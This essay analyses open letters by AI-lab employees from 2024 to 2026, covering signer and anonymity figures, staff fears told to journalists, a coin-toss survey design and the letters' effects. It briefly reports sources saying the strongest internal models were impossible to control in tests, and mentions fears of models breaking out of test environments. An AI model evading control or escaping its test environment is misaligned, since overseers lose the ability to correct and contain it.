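| Amazon letter | November 2025 | Renewable power for data centers, a say for staff over AI, and no use for violence, surveillance or mass deportation | Over 1,000 | All | Unknown |
| *We Will Not Be Divided* | February 2026 | Refuse to let the Pentagon use models for domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight | Over 450, later nearly 900 | About half of the first 450 | Not reported |
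| Court brief | March 2026 | Support Anthropic against the supply-chain label | More than 30 | None reported | Google's chief scientist |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | US support for international tools to pace automated AI research | 1,134 on the first day | 267 (24%) | Anthropic's chief executive; chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines |

The two largest appeals of 2026 grew differently. *We Will Not Be Divided* roughly doubled in size after journalists began reporting on it, so later signers could see how many people had already joined. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and only about 90 more a day later. The organisers had probably collected most of the names privately, so nobody had to be one of only a few public signers.

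### What anonymity measures

If people hide their names because they fear retaliation, a larger share should sign anonymously when signing is riskier. The figures roughly fit this. About half or more of the signers were anonymous on *A Right to Warn*, *We Will Not Be Divided* and the Amazon letter, all of which made demands of the signers' own employers. Only 24% were anonymous on *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to act.

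According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed that statement. An Anthropic engineer who signed it was therefore agreeing with his chief executive rather than accusing him of something. Still, few people can have felt much pressure to sign. Thezvi quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the first day.

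The appeals also differed in their subject, organisers and kinds of signatories, so a comparison within one list is more useful. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the first day's signatures, with an employer beside every anonymous entry. Counting them by hand gives approximate figures for the four largest groups.

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
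| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 126 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

Google's staff were the most likely to hide their names, by a margin too wide to be chance. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google apparently did not endorse the statement, and it had signed a classified military contract that spring despite letters from its staff. Either fact could have made people there more cautious.

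Endorsement doesn't fully explain anonymity, though, because Anthropic's staff hid their names somewhat more often than OpenAI's. This may be because a much larger share of Anthropic's workforce signed. As more of a company's staff sign, the signers include more people with high thresholds for signing, who are more likely to want anonymity. Meta had too few signers to support any conclusion.

The share of signers who stay anonymous can fall when fear rises. Suppose 60 people at a company sign a letter by name and 40 sign anonymously. Managers then start asking who signed, and 30 of the anonymous signers withdraw. The anonymous share drops from 40% to 14%, although everyone is more frightened. People also sign anonymously for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as fear of abuse from strangers online. Organisers who check identities could ask anonymous signers for their reasons and publish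 how many gave each one.

Some people who signed by name later took much bigger risks. At least seven named signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had left their companies by the end of October: Coxon, Robinson, Liguori, Kirsch, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. There is no sign that any of them left because they signed. It seems more likely that people who worry a lot about AI are more willing both to sign a letter and to do things that can cost them their jobs.

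The same list is some reassurance for anyone who fears that signing will shut them out of the field. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who had signed *A Right to Warn* by name, are on it as Anthropic employees. But they are well-regarded researchers whom a rival wanted to hire, and an engineer with more common skills might not be as lucky.

### What staff tell journalists

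More than two dozen sources described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI to Axios in November 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, says staff were debating whether the companies should keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Some sources said the strongest models had been impossible to control even in internal tests.

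This is far more alarming than *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers said in July that society "may need the option to buy time". One explanation is that the models had changed in four months, which changed people's beliefs. Another is that staff say less in public than they believe, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification.

There is some evidence for both. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern" among researchers and said that the Hugging Face incident had started a shift in thinking. But some people were already stating strong fears openly in July. In a comment beside her signature, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah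 Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. All three could accept the statement, so readers couldn't have told from its wording what any of them feared.

Senior staff have also spoken under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and no reliable way to align these systems. If concern increases with seniority, as he believes, the most concerned staff are also among those best able to bear the risk of speaking publicly.

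The Axios report is good evidence that serious private fear exists, but poor evidence of how common it is. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 16,000 employees between them, according to the LinkedIn figures, and the worried ones are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. They may also overestimate how many of their colleagues agree with them. But Granovetter's warning means we can't assume that everyone who stayed silent is content.

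Reports like this may make a later letter easier to start, because an engineer who thought he was alone in worrying learns that he isn't. A signed letter does this better because it shows who is worried, while readers of Axios can't tell whether their own colleagues are among them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helped to establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows.

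A survey could measure private fear without exposing anyone. Each employee would toss a coin in secret. Those who got heads would answer yes, and those who got tails would say truthfully whether they thought the strongest internal model was too dangerous to release. Nobody could learn a person's opinion from their answer, because it might have come from the coin. If 62% of 1,000 employees answered yes, the coin would account for about 50 percentage points. The other 12 would come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 24% of all staff, give or take six points, would think the model too dangerous. An outside evaluator should run the survey, and it would work only if staff understood and trusted the method.

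### Whether the letters changed anything

In June 2024, Fast Company Middle East asked in *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* whether open letters were bringing diminishing returns. Sceptics can find plenty of evidence in the letters' record since then.

| Appeal | Employers' response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* | OpenAI defended its safety record and welcomed debate | The letter reached the US Senate; California protected some safety staff in 2025 |
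| SB 1047 letter | OpenAI opposed the bill | The governor vetoed it within three weeks |
| Amazon letter | Amazon denied abandoning its climate commitments | No reported concession |
| *We Will Not Be Divided* | Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines | OpenAI and later Google made deals for classified work |
| Court brief | None reported | Google signed its classified contract the next month |
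| *Pacing the Frontier* | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Federal AI safety bills had stalled by October |

The open letter *We Will Not Be Divided* is the clearest disappointment. Hours after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics think its contract still allows a wide range of military uses, even spying on Americans, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. Only about 50 of the first 450 signers worked at OpenAI, so the letter gave OpenAI's leaders little reason to expect trouble from their own staff.

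None of the six groups said what they would do if their requests were refused. The OpenAI staff who brought Altman back in 2023 had threatened to leave. The Google staff who opposed Project Maven had scarce skills, and colleagues were already resigning. Managers can see from a long list of names how many people are unhappy, but they may ignore it if they expect everyone to keep working.

Letters may do more for legislation, though slowly. Saunders (2024) attached *A Right to Warn* to his testimony to a Senate committee that September. The SB 1047 letter failed in its immediate aim even though a poll found that nearly 80% of voters supported the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported. But a year later California passed SB 53, which protects employees who report certain risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

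It is hard to say how much credit the signers deserve for that. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature credited the principles of an expert working group rather than any letter. The law also gives less protection than the signers of *A Right to Warn* wanted. They wanted to protect all current and former employees, including those who went public if no adequate internal process existed.

### Cheap, vague or useful to employers

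As critics point out, people can sign *Pacing the Frontier* in a minute and go back to building the next model. But an engineer on a visa can't risk a stronger protest, and a letter he can sign safely is better than one that is too risky for him to sign. The criticism applies more strongly to senior signers. A chief scientist has authority over research, so signing a letter to the government is one of the smallest things he could do about the pace of AI.

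Vagueness is a more serious fault. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained in 2024 that the people behind *A Right to Warn* had little to say about what safe development would look like in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper safety checks. Microsoft at first denied this. The signers had good reason to be vague, since the confidentiality agreements they were protesting against stopped them from giving details.

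The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had a different reason to be vague, since a stronger statement would have drawn fewer names. thezvi points out that they asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. People who disagree about how bad things are could therefore all sign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

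Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from superintelligence, thought this conceded too much, because readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while some signers meant the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it. It probably was worth it in the description of the danger, because a reader who worries only about hacking can still support the request.

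The vagueness of the request did more damage. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools, but didn't name a sum, a date or an agency. Officials could hold one meeting and say they had done it. If the letter had asked for something specific, such as a working method of checking on other countries' training runs within a year, it might have lost some signatures, but everyone would know whether the government had met the request.

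The third complaint is that such letters serve the companies, either by inviting regulation that shuts out smaller competitors or by advertising how powerful their models are. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he agreed with the statement and believes everyone he knows who signed it was sincere. He suspects people suggest hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said.

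His testimony is good evidence about the people he knows, and some of the comments fit it. Swante Scholz, also at Google, wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely, which would be poor advertising for the company. But employees can be sincere while their employer benefits. A company that endorses a request to Washington can appear responsible without changing its plans, and it can later blame the government if no slowdown happens.

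The complaint would be much weaker if companies took on burdens that their staff had asked them to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for research into how to verify a slowdown in AI development, or publish the conditions under which they would join one. Employees can push for this by addressing their next letter to their company as well as the government.

The engineer's colleagues could write an open letter asking the chief executive either to finish the remaining two weeks of cancelled tests before release or to have the board explain in writing, by a named date, why they were unnecessary. The director would sign first, the visa holders could sign anonymously, and the letter would not be published until twenty people had signed. Those who write the safety report would add that they will not describe the tests as complete. Managers could still refuse the request, but they would then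 need someone else to sign the report.
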